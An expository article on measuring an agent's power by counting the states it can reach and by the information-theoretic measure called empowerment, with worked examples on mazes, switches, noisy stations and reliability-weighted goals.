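# Measuring an Agent's Power by the States and Options It Can Reach

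## What does it mean to measure power by what an agent can still reach?

One way to measure an agent's power is to count the situations it can still reach or the outcomes still open to it. In this literature, an agent is anything whose choices affect what happens next, such as a person, an animal, a robot or a chess program. Researchers have built measures like this in reinforcement learning (the branch of computer science that deals with agents learning to act by trial and error), game programming, artificial life and economics.

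A building has a junction, J, with doors to three rooms, A, B and C. Each room's only door leads back to J. One agent stands at J and another in A. Even before either has moved, most people would say that the agent at J has more power, because it could go next to any of three rooms, while the agent in A could only go back to J. That judgement is about what each agent could do, so it would hold even if both then stayed still for an hour.

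Philosophers call this way of thinking the dispositional view of power. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) summarise power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Money is power in this sense because it helps with many goals, and a person under physical restraint has little power because most goals are harder to pursue. This is power to do things, and it includes power over other people only where the agent can change their situations.

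### States, policies and reachable sets

A *state* is a complete description of the agent's situation at one moment. In the building, a state is a place. In chess, it is the position of every piece, whose turn it is, and the facts about earlier moves that affect which moves are legal, such as whether a king has already moved. In each state, the agent has some *actions* to choose from. The *transition probability* p(s′ | s, a) is the chance that state s′ comes next if the agent takes action a in state s. If every such probability is 0 or 1, the world is deterministic. Otherwise, it is stochastic. For example, if the door to room A sticks one time in ten, the action "go to A" leads from J to A with probability 0.9 and leaves the agent at J with probability 0.1.

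Turner and colleagues use the term "rewardless Markov decision process" for a model made up of states, actions and transition probabilities. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. The usual model in reinforcement learning also has a reward for each state, which gives the agent something to aim at. Without the reward, the model describes what the agent can do, whatever its goal.

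A *policy*, π, is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Turner and colleagues use policies that always pick the same action in the same state. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) uses policies that can choose at random among the actions, with probabilities π(a | s). Either way, the agent observes its current state before acting. An agent that follows a fixed *sequence of actions* chooses all its moves in advance and carries them out without observing the state. In a deterministic world, observing doesn't let the agent reach any more states, because it can work out beforehand where each move will lead. With a sticking door, observing can help, because the agent will notice that it is still at the junction and try again.

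The *horizon*, H, is the number of steps ahead over which one measures reach. The *reachable set* contains the states the agent can get to from its present state s over that horizon, and it comes in two versions. Ji and colleagues write R_H(s) for the states the agent can reach in exactly H steps by some sequence of actions. The states it can reach in H steps or fewer form a set at least as large, R_≤H(s), which is the union of R_0(s), R_1(s), ..., R_H(s).

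In the building, whether the junction J scores higher than the dead end A depends on the number of steps, and on whether one counts the places an agent can be after exactly that many steps or all the places it can reach within them. Suppose that the agents must move at every step. After exactly one step, the agent from J can be in A, B or C, while the agent from A can only be at J. After exactly two steps, the agent from J must be back at J, while the agent from A can be in any of the three rooms. Within two steps, each agent can reach all four places.

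If an agent can stay where it is, it can arrive early and wait, so in a deterministic world the states it can occupy after exactly n steps are the same as those it can reach in n steps or fewer. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) rely on this in *Empowerment*, where they study an agent that can move north, east, south or west, or do nothing, in a maze of square cells. They equate the cells it can occupy after n steps with the cells at a distance of n or less. On an endless grid without walls there are 2n² + 2n + 1 of these, which makes five cells for one step and thirteen for two. Without the option of doing nothing, the agent could occupy only four cells after exactly one step and nine after exactly two.

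Even with waiting allowed, the comparison depends on the horizon. Within one step the agent at J can reach four places and the agent in A can reach two, but within two steps both can reach the whole building, so their counts are equal. If the door of room A locked behind anyone who entered, the agent there could only ever reach A, and the counts would differ at every horizon. Turner and colleagues use the term "terminal state" for a state like this, where every action leads back to the same state.

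When outcomes are uncertain, the definition must also specify how likely the agent must be to reach a state for that state to count as reachable. Alexander Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), defines a strict version of the set that includes only the states the agent can reach with probability 1 in exactly t steps. The loosest version accepts any probability above zero. Room A, behind its sticking door, is in the one-step reachable set of J under the loose version but not the strict one. The plain symbol R_H(s) refers to the loose version.

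### Information, explained with a light switch

Counting starts from the states an agent could end up in. Another approach starts from the agent's actions and measures how much difference they make, and its standard tools come from information theory. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) describes the basic problem of communication as reproducing at one point a message selected at another. An engineer who builds a telegraph does not know which message the sender will pick, so the system has to work for every possible message. The theory therefore deals with possible choices, which makes it useful for describing power.

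Shannon measured information by the logarithm of the number of possibilities. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, and a device with two stable positions, such as a relay, can store one bit. Adding a relay to a group doubles the group's number of possible states and adds one to the logarithm. A teletype with 32 equally likely symbols sends five bits per symbol.

When the possibilities are not equally likely, the measure becomes *entropy*, the average uncertainty about an outcome X before anyone observes it:

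Ent(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, a coin that always lands heads has zero, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits.

Now take a wall switch and a lamp. Let A be the position the agent chooses, up or down, and let S be the state of the lamp a moment later. The *conditional entropy* Ent(S | A) is the uncertainty about the lamp that remains, on average, once one knows the position of the switch. *Mutual information* is the amount by which that knowledge reduces the uncertainty:

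I(A ; S) = Ent(S) − Ent(S | A)

The table works this out for a switch that controls the lamp and for one with a cut wire.

| Switch and lamp | How the agent chooses | Ent(S) | Ent(S given A) | I(A ; S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | up or down equally often | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Working | up nine times in ten | 0.47 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Working | always up | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Disconnected, lamp always off | up or down equally often | 0 | 0 | 0 |
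| Disconnected, lamp flickers at random | up or down equally often | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The flickering lamp is as unpredictable as the lamp on a working switch, but none of the unpredictability comes from the agent, so the mutual information is zero. The third row is a problem for this measure because the switch works, but the mutual information is again zero since this agent never uses it. Mutual information depends on how the agent uses the switch as well as on what the switch can do.

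*Channel capacity* gets rid of the agent's habits. It is the largest mutual information that any way of choosing actions could produce:

C = max over p(a) of I(A ; S)

The working switch has a capacity of one bit in all three rows, and the disconnected switch has a capacity of zero in both of its rows. Capacity depends only on the probabilities p(s | a) that link actions to results.

The measure also needs those probabilities to be causal. Mutual information is symmetric, so a barometer and the weather carry information about each other, but pushing the needle to "storm" does not cause a storm. Salge and colleagues therefore compute the probabilities for an agent that sets its action freely, with no common cause affecting both the action and the result.

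### The original definition of empowerment

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv, computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire, used capacity to measure an agent's control and called the measure empowerment. They wanted something that could guide an organism when it has no specific goal. Natural selection gives poor moment-to-moment guidance, since much of its feedback takes the form of death, and they conjectured that organisms might do better with a local signal of which situations are good to be in. In *Empowerment* (2005), they mention the sugar around a bacterium, the rank of a chimpanzee and the money in a bank account. Each of these is specific to one kind of creature, and having more of it lets that creature do more next.

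Their definition fixes a horizon H and lets the agent pick any sequence A of H actions. S_H is what the agent's sensors register after the last of them. For an agent that starts in state s,

E_H(s) = max over p(a) of I(A ; S_H | S_0 = s)

Empowerment is thus the capacity, measured in bits, of the channel that runs from the agent's actions, through the world, to its own later sensor reading. An agent that can only flip a working switch has a one-step empowerment of one bit if it can see the lamp, and an agent with a disconnected switch has none. A companion paper by the same three researchers, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), describes an agent with a hundred different actions that has no control because they all have the same perceived result. An agent has two futures to choose from if it can reliably bring about either of two states and tell them apart.

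Klyubin and colleagues' definition refers to the agent's sensors, whereas the reachable set refers to states. If an agent senses only which page of a book is open, turning the page with the left hand and turning it with the right count as the same action, but they count as two if the agent also feels its hands. Klyubin and colleagues accept that control an agent never perceives, directly or indirectly, does not count. The difference between the two measures disappears when the sensors reveal the whole state, as Ji and colleagues assume.

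Empowerment also measures potential. The distribution p(a) in the formula is used to find the maximum, and Salge and colleagues point out that an agent drawn to highly empowered states need not choose its actions according to it. Ji and colleagues distinguish *potential* empowerment, the quantity above, from *effective* empowerment, the information that a particular way of behaving actually carries into the future. In their example, a hiker standing on a peak with many trails leading down is in control, and exercises that control by walking down one of them.

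The actions in the formula form a fixed sequence, so the agent cannot adjust partway through. Salge and colleagues expect this to make little difference in most settings, but they cite an example from Philippe Capdepuy in which feedback increased empowerment.

The formula takes the starting state as given, but an agent's control can depend on whether it knows that state. Many staircases have one light and two switches, so whether "up" at the bottom turns the light on or off depends on the position of the switch at the top. A person who knows that position has one bit of control over the light. For a person who doesn't know it and thinks both positions equally likely, "up" and "down" each give an even chance of light, so the capacity is zero. Salge and colleagues give the general result that, averaged over the possible states, empowerment computed with knowledge of the state is never lower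 than empowerment computed without it.

### Three kinds of measure, and where they came from

Empowerment is one of three broad ways to measure the advantage of standing at the junction. The simplest is to count the options, as with the size of R_H(s), or to add them up with weights. Empowerment and its relatives measure how much information the agent's actions can carry into the future. The third way is to average how well the agent would do on each of many possible goals if it pursued that goal optimally, as in Turner and colleagues' *average optimal value*.

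The idea of judging a situation by the options it leaves open has more than one origin. Claude Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) included a rough method for scoring positions, and Hsu (2025), in *Shannon's 1950 chess paper*, lists mobility, the freedom to move one's pieces, among its factors. Eliot Slater took up the same factor that year in *Statistics for the Chess Computer and the Factor of Mobility* (1950). In the 1970s, David Kreps and other economists worked out why a person might want a larger set of options before knowing which one to choose. Their work ranks sets of options and need not count them. Empowerment followed in 2005, in the literature on artificial life and evolutionary computation. These origins were separate but had some connections. Slater's chess paper appeared in the proceedings of a London symposium on information theory, and Klyubin and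 colleagues open their case for empowerment with Othello, where strategy improved once players understood that, other things being equal, they should try to have more moves available.

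## When does counting reachable states give the same answer as empowerment?

In a deterministic world, an agent's empowerment equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of states it can reach:

E_H(s) = log₂ |R_H(s)|

The bars stand for *cardinality*, the number of elements in a set. An agent that can reach eight states has three bits of empowerment, and an agent that can reach only one state has zero bits.

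### The proof

Take an agent in state s that observes the whole state and looks H steps ahead. Its empowerment is the largest value that any way of picking an action sequence A can give to the information about the final state S_H:

I(A ; S_H) = Ent(S_H) − Ent(S_H | A)

In a deterministic world, each sequence leads to one state, so anyone who knows the sequence also knows the final state. The second term is therefore zero, and the information equals Ent(S_H). To maximise it, the agent must make its final state as hard as possible to predict without knowing the sequence.

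Suppose the agent can reach n states and ends in state i with probability p_i. The entropy is the average of log₂(1/p_i), with each state weighted by p_i. Because the logarithm's curve bends downwards, the average of logarithms is at most the logarithm of the average. The average of 1/p_i is the sum of p_i × 1/p_i, which adds 1 for each state with nonzero probability and so is at most n. The entropy is therefore at most log₂ n, and it equals log₂ n only if every reachable state has probability 1/n.

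The agent can attain that maximum. For each reachable state, it picks one sequence that leads there, then chooses among these n sequences with equal probability. Each state comes up equally often, so the entropy is log₂ n, which completes the proof.

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) derive the same identity. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, states it for the strict reachable set, which is the same as the loose one in a world without chance. If a door sometimes sticks, one sequence of actions can end in several states, so the second term is no longer zero and the identity can fail.

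The identity can also fail in a world without chance if the agent doesn't know its starting state, as with the two switches on the staircase. In the working draft *Prediction and Empowerment*, Csaky (2026) therefore states the identity only for a fully specified situation, including the starting state and any hidden random inputs that affect the result.

The logarithm rises with the count, so the two measures always rank any two states in the same order, but they can rank averages differently. An agent that is equally likely to have 1 or 16 reachable states averages 8.5 states and 2 bits. An agent that always has 5 reachable states averages fewer states but more bits, 2.32. The difference matters when comparing whole organisms by their average empowerment, as Salge and colleagues suggested doing in 2013.

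### A grid at five steps

Klyubin and colleagues first tried the measure in a ten-by-ten maze. At each step the agent can make one of four moves or do nothing, and if it walks into a wall it stays where it is. Over five steps it has 5⁵ = 3,125 possible action sequences but far fewer possible destinations.

On open floor, with no wall within reach, there is one cell at distance 0 and 4d cells at each greater distance d, so the agent can reach 1 + 4 + 8 + 12 + 16 + 20 = 61 cells. In the corner of a large room, there are d + 1 cells at each distance d, so it can reach 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 21. In a long corridor one cell wide, it can reach its own cell and five on either side, a total of 11.

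If the agent on open floor can't stay put, every step changes its distance from the start by exactly one. After five steps it is at distance 1, 3 or 5, so it can be in 4 + 12 + 20 = 36 cells. The table gives the counts for all three positions, and its last two columns assume that the agent also can't stay in place by walking into a wall.

| Starting position | Cells, staying allowed | Bits | Cells, must move | Bits |
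|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 61 | 5.93 | 36 | 5.17 |
| Corner | 21 | 4.39 | 12 | 3.58 |
| Corridor | 11 | 3.46 | 6 | 2.58 |

If walking into a wall leaves the agent in place, as it does in the maze, it has the same effect as a "stay" action. Removing "stay" then doesn't change which cells the agent in the corner and the agent in the corridor can reach, but the agent on open floor can reach fewer.

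Scores in the maze ranged from 3.46 bits (11 reachable cells) in the corridor to 5.52 bits (46 reachable cells). No cell could score 5.93 bits, because that would require reaching a full diamond of 61 cells, which is eleven cells wide, and the maze is only ten cells wide.

### Many paths to the same place

An agent that picked one of the 3,125 sequences at random would not end on each of the 61 cells equally often. On open floor, 221 of the sequences (about 7%) end where they began, because there are many ways to go out and come back. Only one sequence (about 0.03%) ends five cells due east. The entropy of the agent's final position is 5.07 bits, well below the maximum of 5.93 bits for 61 cells.

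Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how an agent should choose instead. They started with equal weights on all sequences and applied the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, the standard iterative method for computing channel capacity. After one update, each sequence has a weight proportional to 1/n, where n is now the number of sequences that end in the same state, and further updates change nothing. On the grid, each of the 221 sequences that return to the start gets a weight of 1/221, and the single sequence to the far cell gets 1.

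The weights of all the sequences that lead to one cell add up to 1, so the total weight is the number of reachable cells, 61, and its logarithm is the empowerment. Dividing each weight by 61 gives the probability of each sequence, and every cell then has a probability of 1/61. The proof above reached the same result with only one sequence per cell. Empowerment depends only on which cells the agent can reach, so having fifty routes to a room instead of one does not increase it.

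### Estimating the count by sampling

Checking every sequence soon becomes impossible. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) studies an agent in a three-dimensional block world loosely modelled on *Minecraft*. The agent can move and can pick up, place or destroy blocks. It has twelve actions and looks fifteen steps ahead, which gives 12¹⁵ sequences, about fifteen quadrillion. To score a state, the agent draws 1,000 sequences at random, simulates each one with an exact model of the world, counts the different places where it ends up, and takes the logarithm of that count.

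In a deterministic world, one visit is enough to show that a state is reachable, so the sample never overcounts, but it can miss states. If a share p(s) of all sequences ends in state s, then m random draws all miss that state with probability (1 − p(s))^m. When n states are reachable, the expected number found is

n − Σ (1 − p(s))^m

Salge and colleagues tested the method on five made-up distributions, each with ten reachable states. When all ten were equally likely, fewer than 50 draws gave a good estimate. Uneven distributions needed more draws. In one, a single state took 91% of the sequences and the other nine took 1% each. In another, the shares halved from state to state, from 1/2 down to 1/512. The halving distribution gave a better estimate than the 91% one below 100 draws, because its common states turn up quickly, but a worse one above 100, because its rarest states almost never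 do.

For the open floor, the same formula gives an average of about 33 of the 61 cells found in a hundred draws and about 55 in a thousand, even though a thousand is nearly a third of the number of possible sequences. Each of the four farthest cells has only a 27% chance of turning up in a thousand draws.

The formula is exact for independent draws, although Salge and colleagues call it an approximation because one draw can't find two states. Expected values add up whether or not the events are independent. Their prediction of the average estimate is approximate, because they take the logarithm of the formula, and the average of the logarithms is slightly lower than the logarithm of the average.

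Two states with equal empowerment can therefore get different estimates, and the estimate is higher for the state whose destinations have more routes leading to them. Salge and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because if something blocks one route to a place, the agent can take another. The randomness also helped their agent leave positions where every single step looked like a loss. These are good reasons to use the estimate to guide action, but it measures a mixture of how many places the agent can reach and how easily it would reach them by chance.

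### Dependence on the horizon

At a horizon of one step, the maze agent can reach at most five cells, so its score can take only five values. An agent at the centre of a closed three-by-three room scores the same as one on open floor, because both can take one step in any direction. At a horizon of five steps, the agent in the room can reach only 9 cells, while the one on open floor can reach 61.

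Changing the horizon can also reverse the ranking of two positions. In one step, the agent can reach 5 cells from the centre of the closed room and 3 from the corridor. In four steps it can reach 9 from either, and in five steps it can reach 11 from the corridor but still only 9 from the centre of the room. A short horizon is suitable if the agent must respond to something in the next moment, and a long one if it has time to walk.

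With a very long horizon, an agent that seeks high scores has no reason to prefer one position in the maze to another. In 100 steps it can get from any of the hundred cells to any other, so every cell scores log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits.

The count also includes states that the agent can enter only by losing access to others. In the block world, one type of agent couldn't climb. It usually stayed on the surface because it could never get back up after digging down. Its score still included the places underground, since it could dig to them. Salge and colleagues mention a proposed variant, "sustainable empowerment", that counts only the states from which the agent could return.

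### Dependence on how finely one tells states apart

Counting reachable states requires first deciding which situations count as different. Csaky makes this choice explicit by defining empowerment relative to a variable, such as the agent's position or the colour of a lamp. In a deterministic world, empowerment equals the logarithm of the number of values the agent can give that variable.

Klyubin and colleagues showed the effect with a box in the middle of an open grid. When the agent could push the box but sense only its own position, it scored the same everywhere. When it could also sense the box's position, its scores near the box went up, because two paths to the same cell could count as different outcomes if one of them had moved the box. The agent's actions had the same effects in both cases. When the agent couldn't push the box, sensing it made no difference, and scores were lower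 near the box than elsewhere because it blocked the agent's way.

A detail therefore raises the count only if the agent can change it, but the detail doesn't have to matter to anyone. Suppose that with every step the agent can set a lamp to one of eight colours, and its sensor registers the colour. Each destination now counts eight times, so every position gains three bits and the ranking stays the same. But if the lamp works only in the corridor, the corridor has 11 × 8 = 88 outcomes, or 6.46 bits, and ranks above the open floor.

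Mohamed and Rezende computed empowerment from images of the whole scene, and they argue that this removes the need to choose by hand what the state includes. They reproduced the high scores near a movable box. Using images keeps a designer from leaving out the box, but images also distinguish the colours of the lamp, so the camera determines which states count as different.

In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) describe a case in which irrelevant options give a person more empowerment than the ability to reach their goal. The person has one of four goals and three steps in which to reach it, and a robot decides which controls work. In one setting, the person can flip any of seven switches that have no bearing on any goal. In the other, the switches don't work and the person can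 reach whichever goal they have. The paper counts possible sequences of events over the three steps, rather than end states. With the switches, there are eight possibilities at each step, counting "no change", so there are 8³ = 512 sequences, or 9 bits. With the goals, there are 13 sequences, or 3.70 bits, because the person can reach any of four goals at any of three steps or never reach one. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would choose the switches, and the person would never reach a goal.

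Counting end states instead gives smaller numbers but the same choice. In three steps, the agent can change any set of up to three switches, giving 1 + 7 + 21 + 35 = 64 end states, or 6 bits. The other setting has five end states (the four goals and the starting point), or 2.32 bits.

In the extreme case, the sensor registers every action the agent has taken. All 3,125 action sequences on the grid then count as different outcomes, and every position scores 11.61 bits, even in corners and corridors. Too long a horizon also makes every position score the same. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because an all-knowing and all-powerful agent finds no position better than another.

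When positions vary continuously, as for a robot on a real floor, an agent with any room to move can reach infinitely many points, so a plain count is useless. *C-STEP* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning for mobile agents, therefore adds a small random sensor error with standard deviation ε to the final position. Empowerment, in natural-log units, is then the greatest differential entropy (the continuous version of entropy) that the agent can give its final position, minus ln(ε√(2πe)). Halving ε adds one bit, so empowerment grows without limit as ε approaches zero. The paper drops the second term, treating it as the same everywhere, and ranks states by differential entropy alone. This works if the sensor is equally precise in every state. If it is more precise in one part of the floor, the extra bits there can change which position ranks highest.

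## How reliably must an outcome be reachable before it counts?

In a world without chance, an agent either can or can't reach a given state. When chance affects outcomes, as when a door sometimes sticks, each state instead has a *reliability*, the highest probability with which the agent can bring it about. Counting reachable states then requires choosing a minimum reliability, and that choice can change which of two agents counts as more powerful.

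### Four readings of "can reach"

The loose reachable set contains every state with a reliability above 0, and the strict one contains only states with a reliability of 1. An intermediate rule counts every state whose reliability is at least some threshold p, such as 0.9.

The sticking door to room A shows how much these rules can differ. Each attempt to enter succeeds with probability 0.9, so an agent that keeps trying gets in within n attempts with probability 1 − 0.1ⁿ. Room A counts as possible from the first attempt and meets a threshold of 0.99 on the second. After six attempts the chance of failure is one in a million, but it never reaches zero, so room A is not certain at any finite horizon. Requiring certainty therefore excludes a room that the agent almost never fails to enter. Counting any outcome with a nonzero chance has the opposite problem, because it treats a door that opens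 one time in a million the same as an open doorway.

The remaining reading concerns whether the agent follows a fixed sequence of actions, called open-loop control, or a policy that reacts to what happens, called closed-loop control. Suppose an agent has two steps, one to enter a hall through a revolving door and one to turn. The door lets it out on the west or east side with equal probability, facing the middle of the hall. The library is to the north and the kitchen to the south, so the library is on the agent's left if it comes out on the west side and on its right if it comes out on the east side.

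The sequences "door, left" and "door, right" each end in the library half the time, and no fixed sequence does better. If the agent follows a policy of looking first and then turning towards the library, it gets there every time, and another policy gets it to the kitchen every time. With fixed sequences, the agent's empowerment is 0 bits, because both turns give the same even chance of library or kitchen and its choice therefore carries no information. If it can choose between the two policies, its empowerment is 1 bit. The loose count is two rooms in either case. The hall resembles the staircase light with two switches, except that here the agent learns the missing fact on the way.

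Most work on empowerment uses fixed sequences of actions. Salge and colleagues explain that a whole sequence can then be treated as a single action, which makes the calculation much simpler. Plans that allow for feedback are far more numerous. With two actions and two possible observations after each step, there are 32 sequences of five actions, but more than two billion five-step plans that specify an action for everything the agent might have seen. The expectation that feedback seldom matters much is only a hypothesis, and in the hall, feedback accounts for all of the agent's control.

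The reliability of a single target is much easier to compute, because one can work backwards from the end. Let r₀(s) be 1 if s is the target and 0 otherwise. With n steps left,

r_n(s) = max over a of Σ p(s′ | s, a) r_{n−1}(s′)

An agent with one step left can reach the library for sure from either side of the hall. With two steps left, its reliability is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.

### Two levers against four buttons

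Station A has two levers, and each lever always gives its own outcome. Station B has four buttons, and each button gives its own outcome with probability 0.4 and each of the other three buttons' outcomes with probability 0.2. An agent at either station chooses only once, so it can't use feedback.

At station B, the best way to get each outcome is to press its own button, so every outcome has a reliability of 0.4. Station B leads by four outcomes to two at any threshold up to 0.4, but station A leads by two to zero at any higher threshold.

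| Measure | Station A | Station B |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes with some positive probability | 2 | 4 |
| Outcomes with reliability of at least 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Sure outcomes | 2 | 0 |
| Empowerment, in bits | 1 | 0.08 |

Station A's empowerment follows from the identity for worlds without chance, log₂ 2 = 1. Station B needs the full formula, I(A ; S) = Ent(S) − Ent(S | A), where A now stands for the button and S for the outcome. Someone who knows which button the agent pressed still faces one outcome with probability 0.4 and three with probability 0.2. The remaining uncertainty is

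Ent(S | A) = 0.4 × log₂(1/0.4) + 3 × 0.2 × log₂(1/0.2) = 0.53 + 1.39 = 1.92 bits

The entropy of the outcome given the button pressed is 1.92 bits for every button, so it doesn't depend on how the agent chooses among them. The agent can therefore maximise the information by maximising Ent(S) alone. Four outcomes have an entropy of at most 2 bits. The agent reaches this maximum by pressing all four buttons equally often, since each outcome then has probability ¼ × (0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2) = 0.25. The capacity is 2 − 1.92 = 0.08 bits.

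The symmetry of the buttons makes this calculation possible by hand. For irregular stations, one needs the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm.

Capacity is a long-run rate. Sending messages through station B would take about thirteen presses per bit, and an engineer could approach that rate only by spreading a long message over very many presses. An agent that gets one press can't do this, so the capacity of 0.08 bits does not directly give its chance of success, which is 0.4 for whichever outcome it wants.

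If a failed press is equally likely to produce any of the other three outcomes, the buttons at station B would have to work about 81% of the time to give the agent as much empowerment as the two levers that always work.

### How noise adds outcomes and removes control

Station B has more possible outcomes than station A partly because its buttons misfire. Adding noise to station A has the same effect. Suppose each lever works nine times in ten and otherwise a bell rings. The number of possible outcomes rises from two to three, and the number of sure outcomes falls from two to none. Empowerment falls from 1 bit to 0.9, because the result still identifies the lever nine times in ten, but the bell is equally likely after either lever and so gives no information about which one was pulled.

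Empowerment cannot rise when noise scrambles an outcome that the agent has already determined. But chance can add control if it lets an action work some of the time when it previously never worked. Suppose a station has two levers that both always lead to the same outcome, so the agent has 0 bits of empowerment. Repairing one lever so that it gives a new outcome half the time raises empowerment to log₂(5/4), or about 0.32 bits. Counting only the outcomes the agent can guarantee misses this improvement, because there is one such outcome both before and after the repair.

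Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, worked through an example with three states and two actions. In state 1, the possible results of the two actions overlap. In state 2, each action leads to a different result. In state 3, neither action has any effect, so the agent can never leave. The paper reports 2 raised to the number of bits, which can be read as the effective number of choices. It gives this number for an agent that spreads its choices among action sequences in the most informative way, and for one that picks sequences at random with equal probability.

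| Starting state | How the agent chooses | 1 step | 2 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | most informative way | 1.71 | 2.17 | 2.02 |
| 1 | at random | 1.70 | 1.93 | 1.38 |
| 2 | most informative way | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | at random | 2 | 1.75 | 1.14 |
| 3 | either way | 1 | 1 | 1 |

From state 1, the effective number is above 2 at both two and five steps, which is possible only if the agent can end in any of the three states. The loose count is therefore 3 at both horizons, while the effective number falls back towards 2 at the longer one. One of the two actions keeps the agent in state 1 with probability 0.9. If the agent repeats it, the probability that it is still there is 0.81 after two steps and 0.59 after five, so the agent can end in state 1 less reliably as the horizon grows.

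The figures for random choice fall for a different reason. Five steps allow 32 sequences, many of which end in state 3. An agent that starts in state 2 and picks one at random will usually get trapped, but it could still have chosen either of two results.

Reliability therefore has to mean how reliably the agent could reach an outcome if it tried. Jung and colleagues make the same point with an agent that has 100 actions, 99 of which lead to one state and the last to another. If the agent chooses at random, its action and the resulting state share only about 0.08 bits of information. Station B's empowerment is also about 0.08 bits, which is the most the agent there can achieve however it acts. The agent with 100 actions can reach either state for certain, so its empowerment is 1 bit.

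### When a plain count is still safe

The counts of possible and sure outcomes set limits on empowerment. The entropy of the final state can't exceed log₂ of the number of possible outcomes, so neither can the information. And if fixed sequences lead with certainty to m different outcomes, the agent can restrict itself to those sequences and have log₂ m bits, as in a deterministic world. When at least one outcome is sure,

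log₂ (sure outcomes) ≤ E ≤ log₂ (possible outcomes)

The counts of possible and sure outcomes are equal in a deterministic world, but in a noisy one a wide gap between them is a reason for caution. At station B, the possible outcomes set an upper limit of 2 bits, but no outcome is sure, so the lower limit is zero.

Counting also works when outcomes are random, as long as no two actions can lead to the same outcome. Suppose an agent can toss either a silver coin or a gold one. None of the four possible outcomes is certain, but each shows which coin the agent picked. There are at most 2 bits of uncertainty about the outcome, and knowing the coin leaves 1 bit, so the empowerment is 1 bit. The right count is therefore two groups of outcomes, silver and gold. More generally, Jung and colleagues state that empowerment is at its maximum for a given set of actions when no outcome can result from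 two different actions.

Small amounts of noise do little harm, and a standard result called Fano's inequality limits how much. If an agent can hit each of n targets by a fixed sequence with a failure rate of at most ε, its empowerment is at least

log₂ n − h(ε) − ε log₂(n − 1)

where h(ε) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. In the five-step grid, suppose that each move fails one time in fifty and leaves the agent where it was. The agent on open floor can then hit every one of its 61 cells with a probability of at least 0.98⁵, or about 0.90, so it has at least 4.87 bits. The agent in the corner has at most log₂ 21 = 4.39 bits, because failed moves don't take it anywhere new. The plain counts of 61 and 21 rank the two positions correctly.

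Jung and colleagues found a similar pattern with more noise in a standard test problem, where a taxi picks up and delivers a passenger on a five-by-five grid and each move has a 20% chance of being random. Over three steps, the taxi's effective number of successor states ranged from about 5 to about 16 in the cases they plotted. As in the maze without noise, it was generally high in the centre and low in the corners. It also rose near a waiting passenger, where the taxi had the extra option of picking up the passenger.

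The noise in that problem is about the same in every square. Plain counts are most likely to mislead when they are used to compare a noisy place with a quiet one, as with the two stations.

### Weighting each goal by its reliability

A threshold gives full credit to an outcome with a reliability of 0.9 and none to one with 0.89. The alternative is partial credit. Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and Ram Potham, an independent researcher, wanted a measure of human power that an AI system could use without knowing what people's goals are. In their measure, a goal g is a set of states that a person might want to bring about, and V(s, g) is the probability that the person succeeds from state s. As Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, define it, the person's power is

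W(s) = log₂ Σ V(s, g)^ζ

where the sum runs over all possible goals and the exponent ζ (zeta) sets how heavily unreliability counts against a goal. For a single choice by someone who makes no mistakes, with each outcome as a separate goal, the formula becomes

W = log₂ Σ max over a of P(s | a)^ζ

Here the sum adds up each outcome's reliability raised to the power ζ. At station A, both outcomes contribute 1 for any ζ, so W = log₂ 2 = 1 bit. At station B, the sum is 4 × 0.4^ζ.

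| Exponent | Station A: sum | Station A: power | Station B: sum | Station B: power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ζ = 1 | 2 | 1 bit | 1.6 | 0.68 bits |
| ζ = 2 | 2 | 1 bit | 0.64 | −0.64 bits |

The exponent ζ connects the loose and strict counts. As ζ approaches 0, the contribution of every outcome with positive reliability approaches 1, so the sum approaches the loose count. As ζ grows without limit, only outcomes with reliability 1 still contribute, so the sum approaches the strict count. Station B ranks above station A only if ζ is below about 0.76.

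With ζ = 1, the sum measures how much the buttons improve a person's chance of getting what they want. Suppose a person at station B is equally likely to want any of the four outcomes. They get the one they want 40% of the time, but would get it only 25% of the time if the buttons did nothing and the four outcomes came up equally often. The ratio of these two chances is 1.6, which equals the sum. Dividing the sum by the number of goals gives the average chance of success, which brings the measure close to average optimal value.

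At this exponent, W is never lower than empowerment for a person who makes no mistakes. To prove this, let m(s) be the reliability of outcome s, let Z be the sum of the m(s), and let q(s) = m(s)/Z, which is a probability distribution. Mutual information is the average of log₂ [P(s | a)/p(s)] over actions and outcomes, where p(s) is the overall probability of s. Replacing p(s) with another distribution, such as q(s), cannot lower that average. No action gives s a probability above m(s) = Z q(s), so after the replacement each term is at most log₂ Z, which is W.

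Heitzig and Potham recommend an exponent ζ above 1, because they think a person who can choose between two certain outcomes has more power than one who can choose between two coin tosses. With the silver and gold coins, four outcomes each have a reliability of one half, so the sum is 4 × (1/2)^ζ. When ζ = 1, the sum is 2, the same as for two certain outcomes, and the power is 1 bit. When ζ = 2, the sum is 1 and the power is 0 bits.

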